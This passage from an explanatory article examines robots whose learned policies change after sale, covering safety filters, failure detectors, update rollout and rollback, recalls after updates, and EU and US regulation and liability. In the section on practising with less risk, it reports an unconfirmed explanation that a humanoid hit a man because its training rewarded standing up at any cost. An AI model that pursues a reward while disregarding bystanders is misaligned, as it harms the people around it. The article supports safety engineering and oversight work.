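| Task and model | No filter | Filter | Filter, plus demonstrations of varied paths | Filter, plus demonstrations of avoiding obstacles |
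|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The arm hit the obstacle in every run without the filter and in none with it. However, the filtered arm often failed to finish the task, because the filter had pushed it into positions that were missing from the policy's training data. Training on the same number of demonstrations with more varied paths solved much of this problem. A manufacturer therefore can't add a filter to a finished policy and assume the robot will still complete its tasks.

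These results also show why an envelope is easier to test than a policy. Each combination of task, model and training data had only 20 filtered runs, which leaves an upper bound of 14% on its collision rate. But the same filter protected all 12 combinations, and 240 runs without a collision lower the filter's bound to about 1.2%. That bound applies only to stationary obstacles like those in the test.

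Huang and colleagues also found that the filter was still necessary after the better training. When they switched it off, π0.5 collided in 20% to 35% of its runs with the sponge and 50% to 65% of its runs with unfamiliar obstacles.

### Hot pans and moving people

A filter needs correct and timely measurements. It can't slow the robot for a child hidden behind a cupboard door. If the distance reading is 0.2 seconds old, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second may be 30 centimetres closer than the reading shows. The speed limit also doesn't stop people from walking into the robot. The robot would have to back away to keep its distance from someone approaching, and there may be a wall behind it.

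Mathematical safety guarantees tend to come with conditions. *X-Safe* (2026) describes a safeguard that works with different robot arms and needs no extra training. Its guarantees hold even if the policy actively steers the arm towards a collision, but only in nearly static surroundings, so they would not cover a family kitchen at breakfast.

A distance filter also treats a pan of boiling water like an empty one. The robot could keep half a metre away from everyone and still spill the water on a toddler. It should carry the pan more slowly, keep it level and stay further away from people, but it can do so only if something in the system recognizes that the pan is hot.

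An owner could give a robot safety rules in plain language. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) studies whether one learned filter can handle several such rules, including some that were not in its training, and intervene when a policy proposes a movement that might break one. Engineers have to test a learned filter much as they would test a policy, but this is still easier than testing every robot separately, as long as the filter stays frozen while the policies change.

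Some chores also require the robot to come closer than its distance limit allows. A robot that must stay half a metre from people can't hand anyone a cup, and one that treats a drawer as an obstacle can't open it. For such tasks, engineers have to relax the distance limit and rely on force and speed limits, which can make an injury less severe but may not prevent it.

Safety functions can themselves be faulty. Universal Robots' *Software improvement to improve detection of mechanical damage* describes a fault that the Danish robot maker found during internal tests of two of its arms. Under extreme conditions, the safety system could stop an arm so harshly that repeated stops damaged a joint. If the joint eventually failed with someone in reach, that person could be seriously injured or killed. The company knew of no such case and issued a software update. Even robots with a fixed envelope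 will therefore need some safety updates, but far fewer than one a night.

### Practising with less risk

Robots that learn by trial and error have to make some mistakes. The 2025 review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* found that researchers had mostly tested reinforcement learning for VLAs in simulation, partly because practice on real robots can be unsafe. AGIBOT, Humanoid and Physical Intelligence have since published results from real robots, but trained staff prepared or supervised the robots' practice.

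The reward used in training can encourage dangerous movements. In February 2026, a man tried to catch a falling Unitree G1 humanoid, and it hit him in the nose as it got up. Futurism quotes a commenter who says he works for another robotics company and blames training that rewards the robot for doing "whatever it takes to stand up". That explanation is unconfirmed, but a reward for standing that takes no account of bystanders could plausibly have this effect.

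Engineers can limit what the robot tries. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses simple geometric rules to keep a real robot's practice safe without a supervisor. When the robot gets stuck, it replays a part of the original demonstration that worked. Such rules could keep an arm inside the space in front of a drawer, but they wouldn't control how hard it pulls.

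A second controller can also take over when a robot enters an unsafe state. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot practises walking, and a recovery controller steps in when it leaves a safe region defined by engineers. The training method accounts for some movements coming from the recovery controller instead of the policy. This reduced falls during training. The researchers want robots to be able to learn on their own hardware without extensive practice in simulation, but they have not yet tried the method on a real robot. They also stress that the recovery controller can fail and that the method does not replace emergency stops or human supervision.

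*SafeDojo* (2026) moves the risky practice into a learned video model, which predicts what the cameras would show after each movement. The policy learns from one network that judges whether the predicted attempt succeeds and another that estimates the chance of unwanted contact. Over five tasks on a real arm, this method had the best average results of the methods compared, both for finishing the task and for finishing it safely. Mistakes made in the video model cause no physical damage, but the model may wrongly predict how a worn drawer moves, just as a simulator can.

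The most cautious arrangement would let a home robot practise only in simulation or at the company's own sites. In the home, it would learn from ordinary chores without deliberately trying new movements, so it would learn more slowly there.

### Detecting a failure as it happens

A robot that can tell when a task is going wrong can stop or ask for help before it does damage. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that gives a VLA a failure score at each moment of a task and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A single detector is meant to cover many tasks, including ones that are new to the robot.

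Engineers can set the threshold with a method called conformal prediction. For example, they can record the highest failure score in each of 99 successful runs, order these scores from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at the 95th. A new successful run under the same conditions then has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. *SAFE* uses a version in which the threshold changes over the course of the task.

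At 50 tasks a day, a 5% false alarm rate means two or three false alarms daily. To lower the rate to 1%, the engineers would have to set the threshold at the highest score from 99 successful runs. Collecting those runs takes one robot about two days, but a robot that trains every night has a new policy by then, and its scores may no longer be comparable with the earlier ones.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, not how many failures the detector misses or how late it detects them. To study the timing, *FailureSpot* (2026) went through recordings frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly went wrong, for example by missing an object or getting stuck. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals and raises an alarm if either crosses its threshold. One reliably detects many failures, including dangerous ones, and the other can detect a failure before the robot starts to move erratically.

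Detectors must also work in conditions that differ from the calibration runs, such as new lighting. *SAFECAST* (2026) examines whether training on slightly altered versions of the same situations makes detectors more robust.

A robot can also complete a task while doing something harmful. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, GR00T without a filter closed the drawer in 14 of 20 runs but hit the obstacle in all 20. A detector that checks only for failed tasks could count those 14 runs as successes.

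### From log to rollback

A company that wants to add drawer-lifting to its policy could release the change in eight steps.

1. It logs failures and interventions, along with the weights, software and hardware of each robot involved.
2. Engineers train a new version on the recordings and keep the old one.
3. In a regression test, the new version repeats chores and staged hazards that the old version handled correctly, including the dummy hand.
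4. The engineers run thousands of further variations in simulation, including some that would be too dangerous to stage.
5. In a silent trial, the new version receives live camera images in real homes and computes movements, but the old version still controls the robot. Engineers look for cases where the two disagree.
6. The company releases the new version to a small group. At 50 tasks a day each, 100 robots complete 30,000 tasks in six days.
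7. It monitors injuries, interventions and failures, and also how often the safety filter has to step in.
8. If something goes wrong, it restores the old version.

The silent trial is safe, but it can't show what would have happened if the new version had controlled the robot. If the new version would have lifted the drawer but the old one pulls it straight, the next image shows a jammed drawer, whether or not lifting would have opened it. A silent trial is therefore better at revealing that a robot would no longer slow down near people than at showing whether it can open the drawer.

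Tracking how often the filter intervenes could reveal drift before anyone gets hurt. If the filter slowed a robot twice a day in March and ten times a day in April, the policy has probably begun to move the robot faster or closer to people.

*RoboLineage* (2026) describes software that links each new robot policy to its training data and to the policy it came from, and records any tasks on which performance has dropped. The software then recommends releasing the new policy, holding it back, returning to an old one or collecting more data, and a person has to confirm the decision.

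Average results in the regression test can hide problems. *Physical AI* (2026), a review, warns that a better average across a fleet can conceal worse performance with one version of a gripper. Robots of the same model may also differ in camera position or fingertip wear. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on testing models that predict how the world will change, points out that a test may pass in three of four configurations both before and after an update, even though one configuration got worse and another got better. It recommends keeping every individual result. A changed result should be investigated, but it does not prove there is a fault, because a change to the test software can also cause it.

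### Are the checks worth the trouble?

Some evidence suggests that checking updates improves performance as well as safety. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model directs the robot policy π0.5 and writes notes about what works. The system also retrains π0.5 on successful steps from the robot's own attempts. After a trial period, the system adopts a new version only if it does better on the skills it was meant to improve and neither overall success nor earlier improvements fall by more than a set margin.

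After 100 attempts at each of ten simulated tasks, the system succeeded in 73.8% of new trials. A version that kept its notes but never changed its weights reached 64.8%. Another version, which retrained every 30 attempts and adopted every new policy without checking it, reached 65.8%, only one percentage point more. Some of the full system's advantage over this version may come from better timing, because the full system also decides when to train. On three tasks with a real robot, success rose from 38.3% with fixed weights to 50.0% with checked updates.

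These checks measure success, not safety, and the trial period takes place during real work. They could also let success decline gradually. If the margin were three points and the system compared each version only with the one before, ten updates could in principle lower overall success by 30 points.

Restoring old weights may not restore old behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that notes written during a failed trial may contain advice against using the policy, and the robot would keep following that advice after the old policy was restored. Their system therefore marks such notes as unverified after every trial. *Physical AI* recommends restoring a complete configuration that has already passed its tests, then checking the calibration and running a physical test before the robot goes back to work. A robot that learns on site would need dated copies of its notes, recordings and adapters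 as well as its weights.

### What has gone wrong after updates

In February 2021, owners of two models of Roomba robot vacuum complained that a software update had made their machines behave as if drunk. The robots bumped into furniture and couldn't find their charging docks (Griffin, 2021, *Robot vacuums go out of control after software update*). The manufacturer, iRobot, said a fix might take several weeks and rolled back the software for some customers. IFLScience quotes one owner whose robot still spun around and hit furniture after the rollback.

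Cars provide better-documented cases. Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla sent an update to drivers testing its driver-assistance software. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which Tesla filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the update could interrupt communication between two chips when a car woke from a standby mode. The car's neural networks then ran less consistently and sometimes misjudged how other vehicles were moving, which could make the car brake unnecessarily. Reports of the problem arrived the next morning. Tesla cancelled the update where it could, switched off automatic braking or restored older software, and began sending out a fix on 25 October. The recall covered 11,704 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

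A fault in Waymo's driverless taxis took longer to find. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces it to a release on 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, so testing the new predictions separately might not have revealed the fault.

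Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. The company identified the cause in October and updated all 3,067 vehicles in stages between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Tesla's fault showed up within hours, whereas Waymo's appeared only when a car encountered a stopped school bus, so it took weeks to diagnose even with thousands of vehicles on the road.

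The update may not have solved the whole problem. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 incidents. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of them happened after Waymo sent it a letter on 5 November with reassurances about its software updates. Some of those cars may not have received the new software yet. But the US transport safety board, the NTSB, is also investigating incidents on 12 and 14 January, after the update had reached every car, and has not yet determined their cause.

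Humanoid robots have injured people too, but the published accounts don't attribute the injuries to updates. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) describes how a Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a martial arts show, and she lost four teeth. The AI Incident Database lists a similar case from June 2026, in which a Unitree G1 kicked a boy in the abdomen. In 2025, a Unitree H1 thrashed during a test, which OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) attributes to badly tuned balancing software.

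By early December 2026, no public account had linked an injury to an update of a home or humanoid robot, or to something such a robot had learned on site. This is weak evidence that such changes are safe, because few robots yet learn in people's homes. Accident reports also seldom include the robot's software version or the date it last changed, so a link to an update could easily go unnoticed.

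## Who approves and answers for a robot that changed after sale

Before selling a machine in the European Union, the manufacturer puts a CE mark on it to declare that it meets the EU's safety requirements. If a robot later learns to lift a worn drawer, or stops waiting for a child's fingers, it still carries the mark based on its old policy.

Authorities can require manufacturers to assess in advance how a robot may change after sale, and courts can make somebody pay for any harm those changes cause. The EU relies on both, and several of its rules are changing at about the same time.

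| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, enters into force |
| 9 December 2026 | Products that reach the market after this day fall under the new Product Liability Directive |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for new AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation to apply |

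### When a robot needs an outside assessor

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but two of the exceptions concern machine learning. An independent organization, called a notified body, must take part in assessing any safety component that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and uses machine learning to ensure a safety function. The same requirement applies to a machine with a built-in system of this kind, but it covers only that system.

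A safety function is one that reduces a risk and whose failure could increase it. A policy that opens drawers therefore doesn't need assessment by a notified body merely because it learns. If separate, fixed software limits the arm's speed near people, the manufacturer can do the assessment. But if the manufacturer relies on the policy to detect fingers in the drawer, the policy performs a safety function, and a notified body has to do the assessment because the policy learns. This gives manufacturers a good reason to keep learning out of safety functions.

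The notified body can examine a sample of the design, approve the manufacturer's quality system, or check every machine individually. Individual checks are hardly practical for 10,000 robots. A manufacturer with an approved design has to go back to the notified body whenever it makes a change that might affect safety, which could mean daily if the robot's safety system retrains every night. For such a robot, approving the quality system is probably the only workable route.

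The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it's unclear whether the term covers models that companies freeze before sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the term depends on what a system can do and not only on when it learns. According to the same analysis, as published by Cristal Standards (2025), most components based on machine learning will probably have to meet the stricter requirements, even if their weights never change after sale. A frozen model that performs a safety function would then also need assessment by a notified body.

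Testing companies earn money from assessments, and parts of the regulation suggest a narrower reading. The regulation requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its lifecycle, which sounds more like learning after the sale. The European Commission's guide could settle the question, but when IBF Solutions described it in 2026, only draft chapters were available, and their content could still change.

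The EU's Machinery Regulation clearly covers warehouse robots, but it isn't clear whether it covers home robots. It excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, give washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. A robot vacuum easily fits this description, but a humanoid that folds towels and carries pans could plausibly count as either an appliance or a machine. If it is an appliance, its manufacturer has to follow the radio equipment rules and, for risks those rules don't cover, the General Product Safety Regulation, which treats a product's ability to learn as relevant to whether it is safe.

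### Changes the manufacturer planned

A machine needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(16) of the Machinery Regulation, the European Union applies this term to a physical or digital change only if it meets all of the following conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
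- It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever modifies a machine in this way takes on the manufacturer's duties for that machine. A warehouse operator that trains its robots to do something dangerous that the manufacturer didn't plan for could therefore have to assess them and declare them safe. Article 18 exempts private owners who modify their own robots for their own use.

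A company can avoid these new assessments by planning for its robots to learn, but it has to do more work before the sale. Its risk assessment must cover the hazards it can foresee from the robot's intended evolution and, according to the recitals, should also address software updates it already foresees. The definition doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. An assessor can learn almost nothing from "the robot will improve with use", but engineers can test a specific claim such as "the robot may learn to lift drawer fronts by up to three centimetres".

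Slow drift may not count as a substantial modification. If nightly training gradually brings a robot closer to people, the risk increases without anyone having planned the change. But engineers would fix the problem by restoring the old weights rather than adding a guard, so the change might not meet the last condition. It is also unclear who carried out the modification if the robot retrained itself. The manufacturer must still correct, withdraw or recall its robots if it has reason to believe they don't meet the safety requirements.

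Planned changes must also meet other requirements. Neither the robot nor its operator may change settings or rules if doing so could create a hazard, even while the robot is learning. A self-evolving robot must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at any time.

This suits a robot arm that stacks boxes in a marked area, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose robot. If the manufacturer defines the task as "household chores", the limit excludes very little. If the manufacturer lists every permitted chore, the robot can't learn a new one without going beyond the definition.

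The regulation also requires records that could help investigators link an accident to an update. Machines must collect evidence of changes to their software. Logs of safety software versions must stay available for five years, and self-evolving machines with software-based safety systems must keep data on safety decisions for one year. But authorities can request these safety logs only to check whether the machine meets the requirements, and the regulation gives an injured owner no right to see them.

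### The AI Act's rules for systems that keep learning

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act contains two rules written for high-risk systems that learn after the sale. Under Article 43(4), a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. A robot that records a bad grasp as a success and then trains on it has a similar problem.

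Neither rule now applies directly to robots that count as machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the AI Act's articles apply. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect several parts of the AI Act, including the section that contains Article 15, so the rule on feedback loops should eventually apply to some robots.

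The Commission does not have to carry over Article 43, so robot makers have no explicit assurance that changes they documented in advance will not require a new assessment. This may not matter much in practice, because the Machinery Regulation's definition already excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned.

The new requirements may also leave out most of what a robot learns. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI in a product as high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and product law requires an outside assessment. A learned system that detects fingers could meet both conditions, but a policy that opens drawers probably wouldn't.

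The AI Act still applies directly to radio equipment, so it might cover a home robot with Wi-Fi if the robot counts as an appliance, even though it doesn't cover a factory robot in this way. But manufacturers can usually assess the ordinary safety of radio equipment themselves, in which case the robot's AI wouldn't be high-risk.

### Double assessment or a gap in protection

Manufacturers wanted machinery removed from the AI Act because they feared having to satisfy two laws for one machine. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026), Siemens and the chip-equipment maker ASML lobbied for the change, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, personally pushed for it. In principle, a manufacturer will no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks.

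The complaint about duplication was reasonable, since assessing the same emergency stop twice would add cost without necessarily making anybody safer. But it is a weaker argument against assessing changes after the sale, because even a single law can require a manufacturer to test every new version of a safety system.

Workers' advocates worry about the period before the new requirements arrive. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* gives the example of a forklift truck whose AI fails to recognize a person and doesn't brake. The driver stops in time, but without a record of the failure, nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system caused it. The article argues that responsibility should stay with those who design, make and deploy the technology. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, a German body that works on occupational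 safety standards, notes that the machinery amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

Social Europe describes the wait until August 2028 as a "two-year limbo". Moving machinery out of the AI Act didn't cause all of that delay, because the Omnibus also postponed the Act's requirements for AI in other products to the same date. But the move does make the outcome less certain, because the Commission still has to write the requirements for machinery, whereas the AI Act's requirements already exist in full.

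Until it does, manufacturers can follow standards developed for the AI Act. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) calls this an interim presumption of conformity, under which authorities will presume that a high-risk system built to those standards meets the corresponding machinery requirements. Workers' advocates object that a standard can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

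### What the robot standards add

ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots, with one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. ISO 13482 covers robots that work close to people outside factories. Its 2014 edition applies to personal care robots, and its revision widens the scope to service robots in general. Both standards are voluntary, but once the European Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows it can presume that its robot meets the EU legal requirements the standard covers.

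Both standards start from a risk assessment of the robot's intended use. If an arm that stacks boxes gets a new gripper or a new job, the people responsible have to reconsider it. This works well when an engineer decides on the change, but a policy that shifts slightly every night may never change enough at once for anyone to reconsider the assessment. The standards are more useful for the safety envelope, because they set requirements for functions such as emergency stops and speed limits.

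Manufacturers must assess the risks even where the EU has not yet published harmonized standards. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to use current technical standards and, to avoid liability, to also consider the state of science and technology. A company whose robots learn on site might therefore struggle to justify ignoring the published research on forgetting.

### Who pays after an injury

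The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) governs compensation through national laws that each member country must adopt. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider how its ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

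Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it first supplied the product. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from something within the manufacturer's control, such as a software update or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A company that can still send updates to a robot generally counts as having this control.

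A manufacturer therefore can't avoid liability by freezing a model and leaving known dangers in place. Liability is less certain when a robot learns on site, because the manufacturer may never have seen the weights that caused the accident. But if the robot learned as intended, using the manufacturer's own software, the company would struggle to argue that someone else was responsible for the resulting behaviour.

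An injured person could hardly work out what went wrong by examining the robot's billions of weights. Courts can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also ease the burden of proof if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to meet. Compensation may be lower if the injured person was partly at fault, for example by teaching the robot to work dangerously close to them.

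The older rules still apply to a robot that reached the market in November 2026, even if it receives a faulty update in 2027. They stop applying if the robot is substantially modified, because the new directive's recitals treat such a product as newly supplied.

### American practice and the FDA's change plans

No US authority has to approve an ordinary home or warehouse robot before it goes on sale. Companies must report serious defects in consumer products to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can seek a recall if a product is dangerous. OSHA, the workplace regulator, has no standard specifically for robots and relies on general rules, including employers' duty to protect workers from recognized hazards.

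Injured people can sue under state law, where courts have traditionally asked whether the product was defective when it left the seller. That test is hard to apply to a robot that learned something dangerous six months later. The owner's lawyer could argue that the robot was defective from the start because it could learn such behavior. The EU's new directive addresses the problem much more directly.

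In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can approve a plan for later changes at the same time, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. In its guidance, the FDA calls this plan a predetermined change control plan and describes three parts: the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer must also explain whether all devices will receive the same change or each will adapt to its own site.

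A similar plan for the drawer robot, with invented limits, might contain the following rules:

- The robot may learn to lift a drawer front by up to three centimetres, using no more than 30 newtons of force.
- Each new version must wait for a dummy hand in 300 out of 300 trials and perform old chores as well as a fixed reference version.
- The company must restore the old version if the safety filter starts intervening twice as often.

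At one minute per trial, the dummy-hand test takes five hours for an update shared by the whole fleet. If 10,000 robots each train on their own homes, every round of training requires 50,000 hours of testing. A manufacturer with a plan can therefore avoid repeated applications, but it must still repeat the tests. A regulator might accept lighter testing of local changes where a fixed envelope deals with all the serious hazards.

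Medical software is also easier to plan for than a home robot. A program that looks for tumours in scans has a narrow job, and engineers can test each version on the same labelled images. A home robot does many jobs around moving people, and a plan for opening drawers is of little use for handling hot pans.

### One drawer, three kinds of change

Suppose the drawer robot is on sale in the EU, counts as machinery and has a fixed safety envelope.

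If the owner stores the note "lift, then pull", the robot uses a feature the manufacturer planned and its weights stay the same, so the note shouldn't require a new assessment. If the robot follows the note and drops the drawer on somebody's foot, the manufacturer may be liable, because a family can reasonably expect a robot to follow such a note safely. The manufacturer would have a better defence if the owner had switched off a safeguard and told the robot to pull as hard as it could.

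A local weight update can also be a planned change if the manufacturer sold the robot with this kind of learning and assessed its foreseeable hazards. After an accident, however, the manufacturer would need to know which weights the robot was using that day. If it kept no copy of them, it would have trouble showing that the robot was safe. A warehouse operator might instead install an adapter that the manufacturer neither planned nor approved. If the robot's new movement then creates a hazard that requires an additional protective device and a change to the safety controls, the operator takes on the manufacturer's duties. A private owner who did the same at home would not take on those duties, but might find it harder to get compensation from the manufacturer.

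It is much easier to tell who is responsible for a fleet update, because the company trained the new version and sent it to every robot. The company can cover the lifting movement in its original risk assessment. It has to assess the robot again if the update also teaches the robot to use kitchen knives, which the original assessment didn't cover, and this requires a new protective device and changes to the safety controls. The company can also be liable for failing to send an update that the robots need to keep waiting for a child's fingers.
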